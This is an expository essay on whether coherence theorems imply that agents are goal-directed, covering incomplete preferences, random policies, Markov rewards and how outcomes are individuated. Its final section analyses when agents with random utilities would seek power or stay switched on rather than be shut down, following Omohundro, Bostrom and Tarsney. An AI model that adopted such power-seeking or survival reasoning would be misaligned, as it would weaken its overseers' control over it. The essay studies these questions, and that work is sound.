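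Thornley also showed that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent would give up A for a choice between B and C only if at least one of them was no worse than A. The rule could do harm only by excluding B, because B is worse than A, and leaving the agent with C, which is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so the agent would not have given up A.

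Completeness matters for the other axioms too. Thornley points out that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, assumes it when defending transitivity, independence and continuity.

Shah thought the claim that no coherence theorems exist was overstated, and proved a small one in reply. Suppose an agent puts a price on every move between possible worlds, and no circular series of moves loses it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2 and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1. Thornley accepted the proof but observed that it only rules out cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The proof also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. Shah agreed that no theorem meets Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem, though he found the definition odd. He also thought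 people had already made the underlying point about completeness in other words.

*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives a more substantial reply. Wentworth had earlier argued that there is nothing wrong with an agent that won't trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. He withdraws this in the 2023 post, arguing with Lorell that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy. Suppose the agent has mushroom, prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and can get pepperoni only by trading for anchovy first. Because it refuses the anchovy, it misses the pepperoni. It would do better to commit in advance to taking anchovy over mushroom, which fills the gap in its preferences.

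Unlike the woman, this agent only passes up a gain; nobody takes anything from it. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, two characters disagree about whether this matters. One expects sufficiently capable AI systems not to pass up free valuables. The other thinks competition gives systems an obvious reason not to let others pump resources out of them, but sees no equally compelling reason for the stronger requirement that they not pass up gains.

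In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley answered that the pizza agent does badly because it looks only one trade ahead. An agent that foresees the pepperoni trade can make the first trade by applying what he calls the Caprice Rule, which covers missed gains as well as losses. An agent that can't foresee it doesn't know that it has missed anything, so it is under no pressure to change its preferences. Thornley compares it to someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

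Wentworth objected that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered by treating the first trade as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer, and the agent would accept it, then taking the anchovy gives the agent an even chance of ending up with pepperoni or anchovy. If the agent has a preference between this gamble and the mushroom, it can follow that preference, and if it has none, neither choice is dominated.

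Nor does committing in advance always help a short-sighted agent. Suppose that it picks mushroom with probability p and anchovy otherwise. Half the time, picking anchovy would have led to something better than mushroom, and the other half, picking mushroom would have led to something better than anchovy. The chance that it misses out is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the chances are 60% and 40% instead, always picking anchovy reduces the risk to 40%, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument needs some opportunities to be likelier than others. In practice they usually will be, which makes this a limited defence.

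Thornley conceded that once an agent has turned down A for B, it will always refuse A−, as if it preferred B, so each use of the rule fills in some of the agent's missing preferences. He replied that this might take a very long time to make the preferences complete, or might never do so. He also accepted that an agent with a gap seems to have no reason to resist having it filled, and called this a problem he hadn't solved.

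The dispute is about whether a capable agent's preferences would stay incomplete. Neither side denies that an agent with incomplete preferences can have goals. The woman looking for her heirlooms can't rank them, but that doesn't make her less determined to find them.

### Strange goals

Most of the resistance to the first group of cases comes from the thought that these agents do have goals, only peculiar ones. AI Impacts suggests that the twitching agent might be "a creature of more refined tastes", one that cares about whole histories rather than the sum of momentary successes. The robot may like its ten thousand movements as the air traveller likes her round trip, and no record of those movements could prove that it doesn't.

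But a traveller who wants a round trip will rebook if the airline cancels the flight home. Likewise, a robot that really wanted to complete its ten thousand twitches would do something when a wire came loose at movement 6,000, if it could. That robot does have a goal. If a robot's supposed taste for its movements makes no difference to what it does when something gets in the way, attributing that taste to it adds nothing to the list of movements. Fernandez compares this sort of explanation to "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it", which fits any event equally well after it has happened.

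*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* makes a similar point about a robot programmed to find anything that appears blue and shoot it with a laser. The robot is just running its program, so it is wrong to call it a blue-minimiser. We could attribute a more elaborate goal to it, such as minimising the colour blue as represented in its visual system, with an exception for holograms, but the essay regards this as overfitting a curve.

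We can still call such things goals, but one problem is that everything then has them. A commenter on Fernandez's post was prepared to accept this, and said that a bottle cap is goal-directed because somebody made it to keep things in and it does so. But that purpose surely belongs to whoever made the cap. Another problem is that nothing can fail to achieve a goal of this kind. If the robot breaks down at movement 6,000, then breaking down at that point must have been its goal. The shopper, however, can fail to achieve the goal of getting fruit by coming home without any.

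We also couldn't use a goal of this kind to predict whether a machine will repair its motors or resist being switched off, which is what people wanted the argument from coherence to goals to help them predict. AI Impacts makes the related point that the two sides expect such a machine to physically do different things, so their dispute isn't only about the word "goal-directed".

The objection does expose a weakness in the case against it. Shah wanted to count "human well-being" as a goal, but not "pick actions that start with the letter A". He also excluded the goal of following one particular policy, which someone might attribute to a game player that looks up its moves in a table. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* he admitted that he didn't know how to draw the line in theory. These cases are clear enough without a theoretical criterion, but a definition of goal-directedness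 has to supply one.

### The four combinations

The remaining case is an agent with neither property, such as a mechanical arm that follows a fixed table. When shown two fruits, it grabs one according to the table: apple over banana, banana over cherry, and cherry over apple. Its choices are as circular as the shopper's, and it does nothing to get fruit when none is shown to it.

The top row of the table below applies a loose sense of "coherent", in which the twitching robot and the fixed-rule agent qualify because some history-based function fits their behaviour. Neither would qualify if judged by ordinary outcomes, the standard used in the bottom row. The indifferent agent still would, because it satisfies the axioms whatever the outcomes are.

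| | Goal-directed | Not goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | Hospital administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows; robot that wants to twitch | Twitching robot; fixed-rule agent; indifferent agent |
| **Not coherent** | Shopper with cyclic tastes; weak chess player; heirloom hunter with incomplete preferences | Arm that grabs fruit by a circular table |

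## Agents that choose at random

The twitching robot described above works through a fixed list of movements. Shah's version used a random number generator instead, which changes the sense in which the robot is coherent. If a robot raises its left arm today and its right arm tomorrow, in the same situation, its behaviour doesn't reveal a strict preference for either. We can still describe it as maximising utility, but only if we suppose it is indifferent between the two movements.

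### Why mixing doesn't raise expected utility

Suppose an agent takes action a with probability q and otherwise takes action b. Its expected utility is

q × EU(a) + (1 − q) × EU(b),

where EU(a) is what it would expect from taking a for certain, and likewise for b. As q goes from 0 to 1, this formula traces a straight line, so its highest point is at one end unless the line is flat. For example, an agent that values an apple at 2 and a banana at 1, and takes the apple 70% of the time, gets 1.7 on average. It would get 2 by always taking the apple. With more than two actions, the expected utility is still a weighted average, which can't exceed the largest of the numbers in it. It equals the largest only if every action the agent might take is equally good.

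Uncertainty about the world doesn't give an agent a reason to choose at random. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) discusses a driver at an empty junction who would like to ignore the stop sign but worries that a patrol officer is watching. Suppose the chance of an officer is 10%, a fine costs 20 and stopping costs 1.1. Driving through costs 2 on average, so the driver should stop. Tossing a coin to decide would cost 1.55 on average, which is still more than stopping.

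The argument also applies to whole policies. An agent that plans to toss a coin at each of three steps could instead make all three tosses at the start and follow the list of results. There are eight possible lists, each with a probability of 1/8, so the random policy's expected utility is the average over eight deterministic policies. At least one of them does at least as well as the average. If the agent also makes observations, it needs a toss for every history it might encounter, but the reasoning is the same.

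A coin toss is therefore a permissible way to break a tie, but so is taking whatever is on the left. People often seem to value a coin toss as more than a tie-breaker. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) describes a father who can attend his daughter's softball game or his son's concert but not both. He might think tossing a coin is fairest, and strictly prefer it to choosing either event himself. No utility function on the two events fits that preference, because the expected utility of the toss can't be higher than the utility of both events. A utility function on histories can fit it by assigning more utility to attending the concert after a fair toss than to attending it without one. But then the father values having tossed the coin, and his policy is deterministic, because he always tosses it and then goes to the game on heads and the concert on tails.

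The argument assumes that the world responds to what the agent does, not to the probabilities it uses to choose. Icard's exception is a game of rock, paper, scissors against someone who learns your probabilities before choosing a move. You then lose on average unless you play all three moves with equal probability, so the even mix is strictly best.

### The random-number robot

Suppose a robot uses a random number generator to choose its movements, and every movement has some chance of being chosen at each step. This policy is optimal for a constant utility function, because every policy is. The same is true for a utility function that depends only on the weather, which the robot can't affect.

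No utility function makes the robot's policy uniquely optimal. If the run has a fixed number of steps, the policy is an average over all the deterministic policies, with positive weight on each. It can be optimal only if all the deterministic policies have the same expected utility, so any utility function that makes it optimal makes every other policy optimal too. We can't avoid this by rewarding the probabilities themselves, because a history includes the movements the robot made but not how probable they were.

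If the generator only picks between the left arm and the right, the function can be a little more informative. The robot's policy is then optimal under a nontrivial function that subtracts a point whenever the robot turns its wrist. But an agent that always raises its left arm scores just as well.

We can also describe the same robot by counting the random bits as part of it. The generator could have produced all its bits in advance and stored them on a tape. Given that tape, the robot is as deterministic as the one with the fixed list, and the same kind of function makes it uniquely optimal. Alternatively, we could treat each bit as an observation, which makes "left arm on 1, right arm on 0" a deterministic policy.

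An observer can predict the robot's every movement after reading the tape, but can only give probabilities before then. In neither case will the observer find a result that the robot is trying to bring about. Whether the robot's policy is uniquely optimal depends on where we draw the boundary around the robot, which is a reason to doubt that unique optimality has much to do with having a goal.

### A theorem about determinism

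In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only optimal policy for some goal. The *intentional stance* is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. McGregor and colleagues suppose that an observer knows a system's entire policy, and ask when the observer can treat the system as perfectly pursuing some goal.

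In their framework, an agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, and interacts with a *teleo-environment*. At each step, the teleo-environment returns an observation and a signal, which is either "success" or "nothing". The agent doesn't receive the signal. The observer describes the agent as trying to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher probability. (A policy here doesn't specify what the agent would do after an action it never takes.) The teleo-environment represents the beliefs and the goal that the observer attributes to the agent, so it needn't resemble the agent's real surroundings.

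The theorem says that a policy is deterministic if and only if some teleo-environment makes it uniquely optimal among all policies.

To prove that every deterministic policy has such an environment, McGregor and colleagues construct one. As long as the agent follows the policy, each step returns a uniformly random observation and has a 3/4 chance of success. Once the agent has departed from the policy, success never occurs again. An agent that always follows the policy fails n times in a row with probability (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so it is certain to succeed eventually.

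Any agent that departs from the policy might never succeed. Suppose there are two possible observations, and an agent departs only at the third step, after one particular pair of observations. That pair has probability 1/4, and the chance that the first three steps all bring no success is 1/64, since the signal at the third step arrives before the departure takes effect. The agent therefore fails forever with probability 1/256, which makes it worse than an agent that follows the policy. The observations have to be random so that every history has some chance of occurring. Otherwise an agent could depart from the policy after an impossible history without lowering its chance of success. The chance of success has to be below 1 because an agent that was sure to have succeeded already could do anything afterwards.

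The proof in the other direction uses linearity. A policy that isn't deterministic randomises after some history, say by raising the left arm with probability 0.6. Suppose two other policies are identical to it except that this probability is 0.7 in one and 0.5 in the other. The original policy is an even mixture of the two, so its probability of success is the average of theirs. At least one of them does at least as well as the original, so the original isn't uniquely optimal.

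In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Behaviour is uniquely optimal for some task if and only if it is deterministic, so testing for unique optimality doesn't reliably identify agents. The robot with a fixed list passes this test even though it has no goal, while the woman travelling to her brother's wedding fails it if she tosses a coin to choose between two equally fast trains.

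McGregor and colleagues don't claim that every attribution is equally good. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain an agent's behaviour by saying it believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does. They say their framework can't yet identify which explanations are better, but they suspect the answer has to do with agents' limitations.

### The absent-minded driver

The theorem compares a policy with every other policy, including those that require a perfect memory. If the comparison includes only policies that a forgetful agent could carry out, a random policy can be uniquely optimal.

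*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A driver is heading home on a motorway with two exits that look the same. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second gets him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each exit. He passes both exits with probability p² and takes the second with probability p(1 − p), so his expected payoff is

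p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Randomising is strictly better than either deterministic policy available to him.

The earlier argument fails here because the driver can't toss his coins in advance and follow the list of results. He would have to remember his place in the list. If he tossed a single coin before leaving to decide between always continuing and always exiting, he would get at most 1. Tossing a coin at each exit lets him do different things at the two exits, which no deterministic policy can do without memory.

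McGregor and colleagues use a simpler version with infinitely many identical exits, where the driver succeeds only by taking the second. His probability of success is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, so tossing a fair coin at each exit is the only optimal policy among those without memory. The theorem still holds for any restricted set of policies that includes all the deterministic ones, so the exception depends on ruling out policies such as "continue once, then exit".

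With the original payoffs, the driver may be tempted to abandon his plan on the road. If p = 2/3, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so on arriving at an exit he might think it is the first with probability 3/5. Suppose he could now choose a new probability q of continuing, both here and at any later exit. He would expect

0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q),

which is highest at q = 1/3. He would want to change his plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), in which Piccione and Rubinstein answer their critics, reports that Aumann, Hart and Perry rejected this reasoning because the driver controls only the exit he is at. If he assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, he expects 1.6 whatever he does at this one. He is then indifferent between the two actions, as the linearity argument requires,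 and has no reason to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein saw no compelling reason to make this the only way of understanding the problem.

Limited memory can favour randomising in less contrived cases too. In one of Icard's examples, the driver from the empty junction faces 35 stop signs, and brake wear accumulates so that K stops cost 1.1ᴷ in total. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through 3, at an expected cost of about 27.1. A driver who can't remember how often he has stopped can't follow this plan. If he always stops, the cost is 28.1, but if he drives through each sign with probability 0.1, the expected cost is about 27.4.

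In another of his examples, an agent watches coin tosses and has to guess whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. The two are equally likely at the start, and the agent can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99% until the first tail and 90% from then on. This rule is right 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but little better than chance after 500, because by then even the 99% coin has almost certainly produced a tail. The agent does better if it switches back to 99% with a probability of about 3% each time it sees a head while guessing 90%. It is then right about 77% of the time, however long it continues.

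These agents choose at random because of what they are trying to achieve. If the absent-minded driver's home were at the first exit, he would do best to always exit instead of tossing coins, whereas the random-number robot would behave the same way wherever we put its home.

### The coin-flip trader

Suppose a stranger offers an agent 100 trades, each of which costs a cent and brings nothing in return. The agent tosses a fair coin each time and accepts on heads. It loses 50 cents on average, and usually between 40 and 60. The series of trades isn't certain to cost the agent money, since the coin could land tails every time, but the chance of that is only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

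As with the money pump, this is a failure only if the agent cares about money, and an agent that does should have refused every trade. An agent that enjoys tossing coins may be willing to pay 50 cents to do so if it can't toss them for free.

Changing the price helps distinguish these cases. An agent that cares about money might toss a coin over a trade it considers exactly fair, but it should refuse if the stranger asks for a cent more. If the agent still tosses a coin when the price rises to a dollar and then a thousand dollars, it either doesn't care about money or isn't acting on its preferences. The random-number robot would behave like this if its movements happened to press "accept" and "refuse" buttons.

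### How economists model varying choices

People also choose differently when they face the same options twice, and economists don't usually conclude that these people are indifferent between the options. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes two sources of variation in choice data. Different people have different preferences, and the same person may choose differently on different occasions. The paper points out that testing expected utility theory with such data requires some model of how the randomness arises.

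In a *random utility* model, each choice maximises a utility function, but the function varies. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) describes this as drawing a "choice type" at random and then making that type's fixed choices. This resembles the description of the robot that includes its tape, with a different deterministic agent for each possible sequence of bits. The probability that someone picks an apple is the probability of drawing a ranking that puts apples above everything else on the menu. The model therefore rules out a person becoming more likely to pick an apple when cherries are added to a menu of apples and bananas, because any ranking that puts apples above both other fruits also puts them above bananas.

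According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), economists seem to regard random utility as the standard model of rational choice when choices vary. The standard is easy to meet. An agent that picks from every menu with equal probabilities meets it, since we can suppose that all rankings are equally likely. So does a person who draws one of three rankings with equal probability: apple, banana, cherry; banana, cherry, apple; or cherry, apple, banana. This person picks apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, and cherries over apples, each two times in three. Each ranking is transitive, but the person's most frequent choices form a cycle. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* concludes that a random utility model may or may not count as maximally rational, depending on its utilities.

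Limited memory may be one reason choices vary in this way. *Learning, Limited Memory, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) studies agents that base each decision on a random sample of their past experience. If such an agent's behaviour settles down, its choice probabilities match those of a random utility model.

*Perturbed utility* models allow people to prefer randomising. As *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) describes them, the person chooses the probabilities themselves, subject to a cost that depends on those probabilities. Suppose an apple is worth 2, a banana is worth 1, and taking the apple with probability p costs p² + (1 − p)². The person then maximises

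2p + (1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)²,

which is highest at p = 3/4. Mixing is strictly best because the cost bends the straight line into a curve. But a person who values probabilities in this way isn't maximising the expected utility of the fruit, and violates the independence axiom.

Other models assume stable preferences and treat the variation as error. In these models, a person gives each option a fixed utility, adds an independent random error to each, and picks the option with the highest total. Someone who values apples at 2 and bananas at 1 picks a banana only when the errors favour it by more than 1. An observer can estimate what people want from choices that vary, because people make fewer mistakes when the options differ more in utility. But if an agent chooses all its options equally often, these models give every option the same utility, so the random-number robot again has a constant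 utility function.

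## Whether limiting utility to outcomes closes the gap

Shah's construction depends on assigning utility to the agent's own actions. The obvious repair is to let utility depend only on the state of the world. The twitching robot then gets no utility for twitching, and an agent can get high utility only by bringing the world into a good state. If coherence meant maximising a state-based utility function of this kind, perhaps coherent agents would have goals.

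### Staying and switching

An agent controls a lamp that is either on or off. At each step, it can leave the lamp alone (*stay*) or flip it (*switch*). If utility can depend on actions, giving one point for each flip makes switching every time the uniquely optimal policy.

Now let utility depend only on whether the lamp is on. Suppose the lamp starts on, each step is worth 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent that leaves the lamp alone gets a total utility of 10. An agent that always switches has the lamp on only every other step, so it gets 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3. No state-based utility function makes constant switching uniquely optimal, because if one state is better, the agent should stay there once it has reached it, and if the two states are equally good, every policy is optimal.

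The agent has four deterministic policies that depend only on the lamp: keep it on, keep it off, always switch and never switch. A state-based utility function can make either of the first two uniquely optimal from both starting points. It can't do this for "never switch", because if on has higher utility, the agent should turn on a lamp that is off. Only the first two can be made uniquely optimal in this way, and they are also the ones we would naturally describe as having a goal.

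### Rewards that ignore the past

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies a looser restriction. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it numerical rewards. A *Markov* reward may depend on the current state, the agent's action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. This restriction excludes most history-based utility functions but still allows rewards for actions.

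Abel and colleagues asked which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward. A task might be a set of acceptable policies, in which case the reward has to make them all equally good and better than every other policy. It might also be a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind of task, they proved that in some environments there is a task that no Markov reward can express.

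In one of their examples, the agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. With the lamp, "keep it on" and "keep it off" are acceptable, but "always switch" and "never switch" aren't. If both acceptable policies are optimal, staying and switching must be equally good in each state, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal too.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if we can define it by listing the permitted actions in each state and letting the agent choose freely from each list. "Always move in the same direction" fails this condition on a grid. Every square's list must include all four directions, so an agent that keeps turning would also be optimal.

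Such failures are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found sets that no Markov reward could express. The proportion of such sets grew as the policies within a set became less alike.

A single deterministic policy, however, passes easily if it depends only on the current state, because the reward can subtract a point for each departure from that policy. Constant switching passes this way, and so does the twitching robot's policy if its clock is part of the state. To exclude these agents, we have to make the reward independent of actions as well as of the past.

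The limits also depend on what a state includes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes them as applying to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space. If the state on the grid includes the direction of the agent's last move, a reward can subtract a point for every turn, which makes "always move in the same direction" expressible. Using more than one reward also avoids the limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward signals together can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

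### The corridor

Even if utility depends on states alone, some agents without goals still pass. For example, a robot in a corridor of five cells moves one cell left or right at each step, or stays where it is if it hits an end wall. Its policy is always to move left.

Suppose the leftmost cell is worth 1 and the others 0, with the same discount as before. Starting from the middle cell and always moving left, the robot arrives after two steps and earns 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If it went one cell to the right first, it would arrive two steps later and earn about 6.6. Any other deviation also delays its arrival or takes it away from the leftmost cell, so always moving left is uniquely optimal.

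The robot may be trying to reach a charger at the left end, or it may be a clockwork toy that someone put down facing left. The same utility function fits both, because they behave identically in this corridor. The fixed-rule agent raised the same difficulty, since utilities on fruit described its choice of apples over bananas even though it was only following alphabetical order.

We could tell the two robots apart by crossing the wires, so that the command "left" drives the wheels to the right. The toy would end up at the right end, whereas a robot seeking the charger would reverse its commands once it noticed. No state-based utility function makes "always command left" uniquely optimal both before and after the change. Abel and colleagues proved a related result, that for some tasks a reward can express the task in each of several environments separately, but no single reward can express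 it in all of them. But restricting utility to states doesn't require this comparison, and the toy meets the restriction in the original corridor.

### States that never recur

The restriction also needs a justification. Richard Ngo argued in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that the coherence theorems don't provide one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are about an agent's preferences between hypothetical options at a single moment, while the claim that capable agents will appear coherent is about their observed behaviour over time. To apply the axioms to such behaviour, we have to decide whether the outcomes are momentary states of the world or entire courses of events.

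Ngo's example is an agent that pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. If outcomes are states, and the agent could have stayed put, it has paid $150 to be where it started. If outcomes are entire courses of events, it may prefer those that include a round trip. People who use such journeys as examples of incoherence must be treating outcomes as states, but no theorem requires utility to depend on states.

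Sensible agents might also care about more than states. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No single state of the world could show whether you had succeeded, because records of earlier readers might be missing or false. Shah gave Ngo the example of someone who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. A state-based utility function can't represent either of these ordinary goals. So the restriction excludes some agents that have goals, and it still admits the clockwork toy.

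Ngo also pointed out that we never return to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers Berkeley. If these differences put the traveller in a new state, the journey isn't evidence of circular preferences.

The result about the lamp can also fail when states are described in finer detail. Suppose there is a clock next to the lamp, and a utility function gives a point whenever the lamp is on at an even-numbered step or off at an odd-numbered one. If the lamp is on at step 0, an agent that always switches scores at every step, while an agent that ever stays misses a point at the next step. Constant switching is therefore uniquely optimal, even though the function depends only on the state of the lamp and clock.

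In ordinary life, we ignore most such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later, we think they are being inconsistent, even though they now have a memory of refusing it. But the axioms don't rule out an agent that cares enormously about this memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television. We could group outcomes by the features people consider important, but that grouping wouldn't come from the theorems. Ngo concluded that it would be better to give up formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and use Shah's informal idea of goal-directedness. (He later lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the general argument.)

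### Testing copies of an agent

One reply is that we often know more about an agent than its actual behaviour. If it is a computer program, we can save its state and run several copies from the same point. Suppose one copy chooses an apple over a banana, another chooses a banana over a cherry, and a third chooses a cherry over an apple. We can't explain these circular choices by saying that the agent got older or remembered an earlier trade.

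A reviewer of Shah's post argued that the appeal to histories is weaker once we specify a system's full counterfactual behaviour. Shah agreed that expected utility maximisation then has content, but he didn't think this supported the argument he was criticising. That argument assumes only that the system is intelligent, so it can't depend on facts about the system's counterfactual behaviour.

Shah's construction already covers what the agent would do after every possible history, so testing copies of the agent adds something only if the same outcome appears in more than one test. One copy took an apple instead of a banana, and another took a cherry instead of an apple. If "an apple when I could have had a banana" and "an apple when I could have had a cherry" are different outcomes, the preferences are no longer circular.

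### Maurice and the mountains

The philosopher John Broome illustrated this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay when he could have gone climbing.

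Maurice's preferences are circular, but they don't seem unreasonable. We can remove the circle by splitting "home" into two outcomes. He likes staying at home without being a coward better than Rome, Rome better than mountaineering, and mountaineering better than staying at home as a coward.

But we can do this with any circular preferences. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) describes an investor, Herb, who cares only about his returns but picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. If we count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too. In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) raised the same worry that nobody's choices can reveal intransitive preferences if we describe options finely enough.

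Broome's answer was to limit what people may rationally care about. He proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can describe outcomes as finely as we like but require the agent to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one. Maurice's preferences are then acceptable if staying at home really would be cowardly, while Herb presumably has no such justification.

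Limiting utility to outcomes conflicts with the view, which many decision theorists take from Hume, that only combinations of preferences can be irrational. Broome argued that these theorists can't accept his requirements of indifference, and that without such requirements transitivity doesn't limit choices between options an agent could actually face.

Dreier tried to avoid this conclusion by asking Maurice about a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and staying at home when the alternative was Rome. If he prefers staying at home, his concern with cowardice explains the circle. If he doesn't care what the alternative was, his preferences are irrational. On this view, the axioms limit his preferences, but we can't detect a violation just by watching him.

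In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) objects that in some cases this is a question about the wrong option. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but the outcome that changes for her is Rome, where she feels homesick if she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem just as reasonable, yet she may prefer mountaineering to staying at home whatever the alternative to home was. Mamou concludes that decision theory takes a description of what matters to the agent as given and provides no way to judge whether that description is legitimate.

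Broome's own test can also be hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. The test is supposed to settle whether he may rationally treat staying at home after refusing as a different outcome. Filipović argues that we must already have decided this before we can tell whether the feeling changes the value of staying at home. He suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that some kinds of decision don't require transitivity.

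Even if we could apply Broome's requirements, an agent could still be coherent without having goals. The requirements would help exclude the fixed-rule agent, because if it must be indifferent between an apple and a *pomme*, it can't strictly prefer apples to bananas on the English menu and bananas to apples on the French one. But they wouldn't exclude the twitching robot. If it must be indifferent between raising its left arm and raising its right, its list of movements is as good as any other, so it is still coherent. To exclude it, we would have to require it to care about something, and requiring indifference doesn't do that.

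A commenter on Ngo's essay proposed a different grouping, in which two histories count as the same outcome unless some optimisation process in our world is likely to distinguish between them. Presumably no such process distinguishes between the random lists of movements a robot might follow, so no utility function on these outcomes would single out one list. Ngo replied, quoting Shah, that such an argument relies on empirical facts about the people or processes that build agents, and he thought that appealing to coherence then adds little.

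### What random utilities predict

Whether utility depends on histories or only on outcomes affects what we should expect from an agent whose goals we don't know. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that some things, such as resources and survival, are useful for almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests this idea with agents whose utility functions are random.

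In his model, an agent goes through a finite series of choices and chance events to reach one of at least three final outcomes. A random process generates the agent's utilities. It favours no outcome over another, gives every range of utility functions some chance, and has no chance of making the agent indifferent between all outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes.

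Suppose an agent can take a purse or leave it. If it takes the purse, it can choose an apple, a banana or a cherry. If it leaves the purse, it can only get an apple. If we draw the three utilities independently from the same continuous distribution, the apple is best one time in three. Both options are then equally good, and we can suppose the agent tosses a coin. Otherwise it takes the purse, so the total probability of taking it is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Tarsney proved that whenever one path offers everything the other does and more, an agent with randomly drawn utilities is more likely than not to choose the path with more power.

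Sometimes the agent is almost certain to want the purse. Suppose that without the purse it gets one of three fruits at random, but with the purse it can choose a fruit and get it with probability 0.9, and each of the others with probability 0.05. Unless it is indifferent between all three, it expects to do better with the purse. It would even accept a small enough risk of something bad to get the purse.

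Now suppose the random utilities apply to whole histories. The agent has two actions at each of ten steps in a deterministic world, and its first action either takes the purse or leaves it. Half of the 1,024 possible histories begin with taking the purse. If their utilities are independent draws from the same continuous range, the best history is equally likely to begin either way, so the agent takes the purse half the time. The purse still lets it buy fruit, but a history in which it buys fruit is no more likely to have a high utility than one in which it doesn't.

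This result isn't completely general. In a world with chance events, money might let the agent control what it observes, which could be useful even if utility depends on histories. Survival can also be useful, because if switching itself off at the first step leaves the agent one possible history and staying on leaves it 512, the best history almost certainly requires staying on. This reason to survive disappears in a model where the agent keeps all its actions whatever happens to it.

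Knowing that an agent has random utilities over outcomes isn't always enough to predict which path it will probably take. Suppose the first path lets the agent rule out one of the three fruits and get either of the others with equal probability. The second lets it choose a fruit and get it with probability 3/5, and each of the others with probability 1/5. An agent that values apples and bananas at 1 and cherries at 0 expects 1 from the first path and 4/5 from the second, so it takes the first. An agent that values only cherries, at 1, expects 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second, so it takes the second. Which path a random agent is more likely to take depends on how its utilities arise. Tarsney used cases like this to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which a random agent will probably choose.

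The prediction is clearer if an agent might gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every expected utility maximiser. But Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we distinguish between outcomes finely enough.

He also leaves open what happens if agents care about their own actions. An agent might dislike seeking power so much that it refused to, even when seeking power would get it a better outcome. We then couldn't be certain that any given agent would choose more power. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it seems as likely to like seeking power as to dislike it, so agents might still seek power more often than not.

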